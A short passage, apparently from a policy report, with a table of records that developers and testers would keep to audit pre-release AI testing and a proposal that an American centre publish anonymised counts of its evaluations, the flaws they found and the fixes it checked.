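| Sealed list of flaws the developer already knows about | Developer | To avoid crediting the testers with them |
| First version handed over and version released | Developer and testers | To separate preparation from later repairs |
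| Dates of each report, fix and retest | Developer and testers | To check that the fix worked and came before release |
| Staff time spent on each kind of misuse | Developer | To notice if work moved away from untested areas |
| All results, including those that found nothing | Testers | To prevent anyone from choosing only the good cases |

The American centre could start with the evaluations it has already finished. Without naming developers, it could publish how many took place before release and how many revealed a serious flaw the developer did not know about. It could add how many of those flaws the developer fixed before launch, and how many of the fixes it checked.
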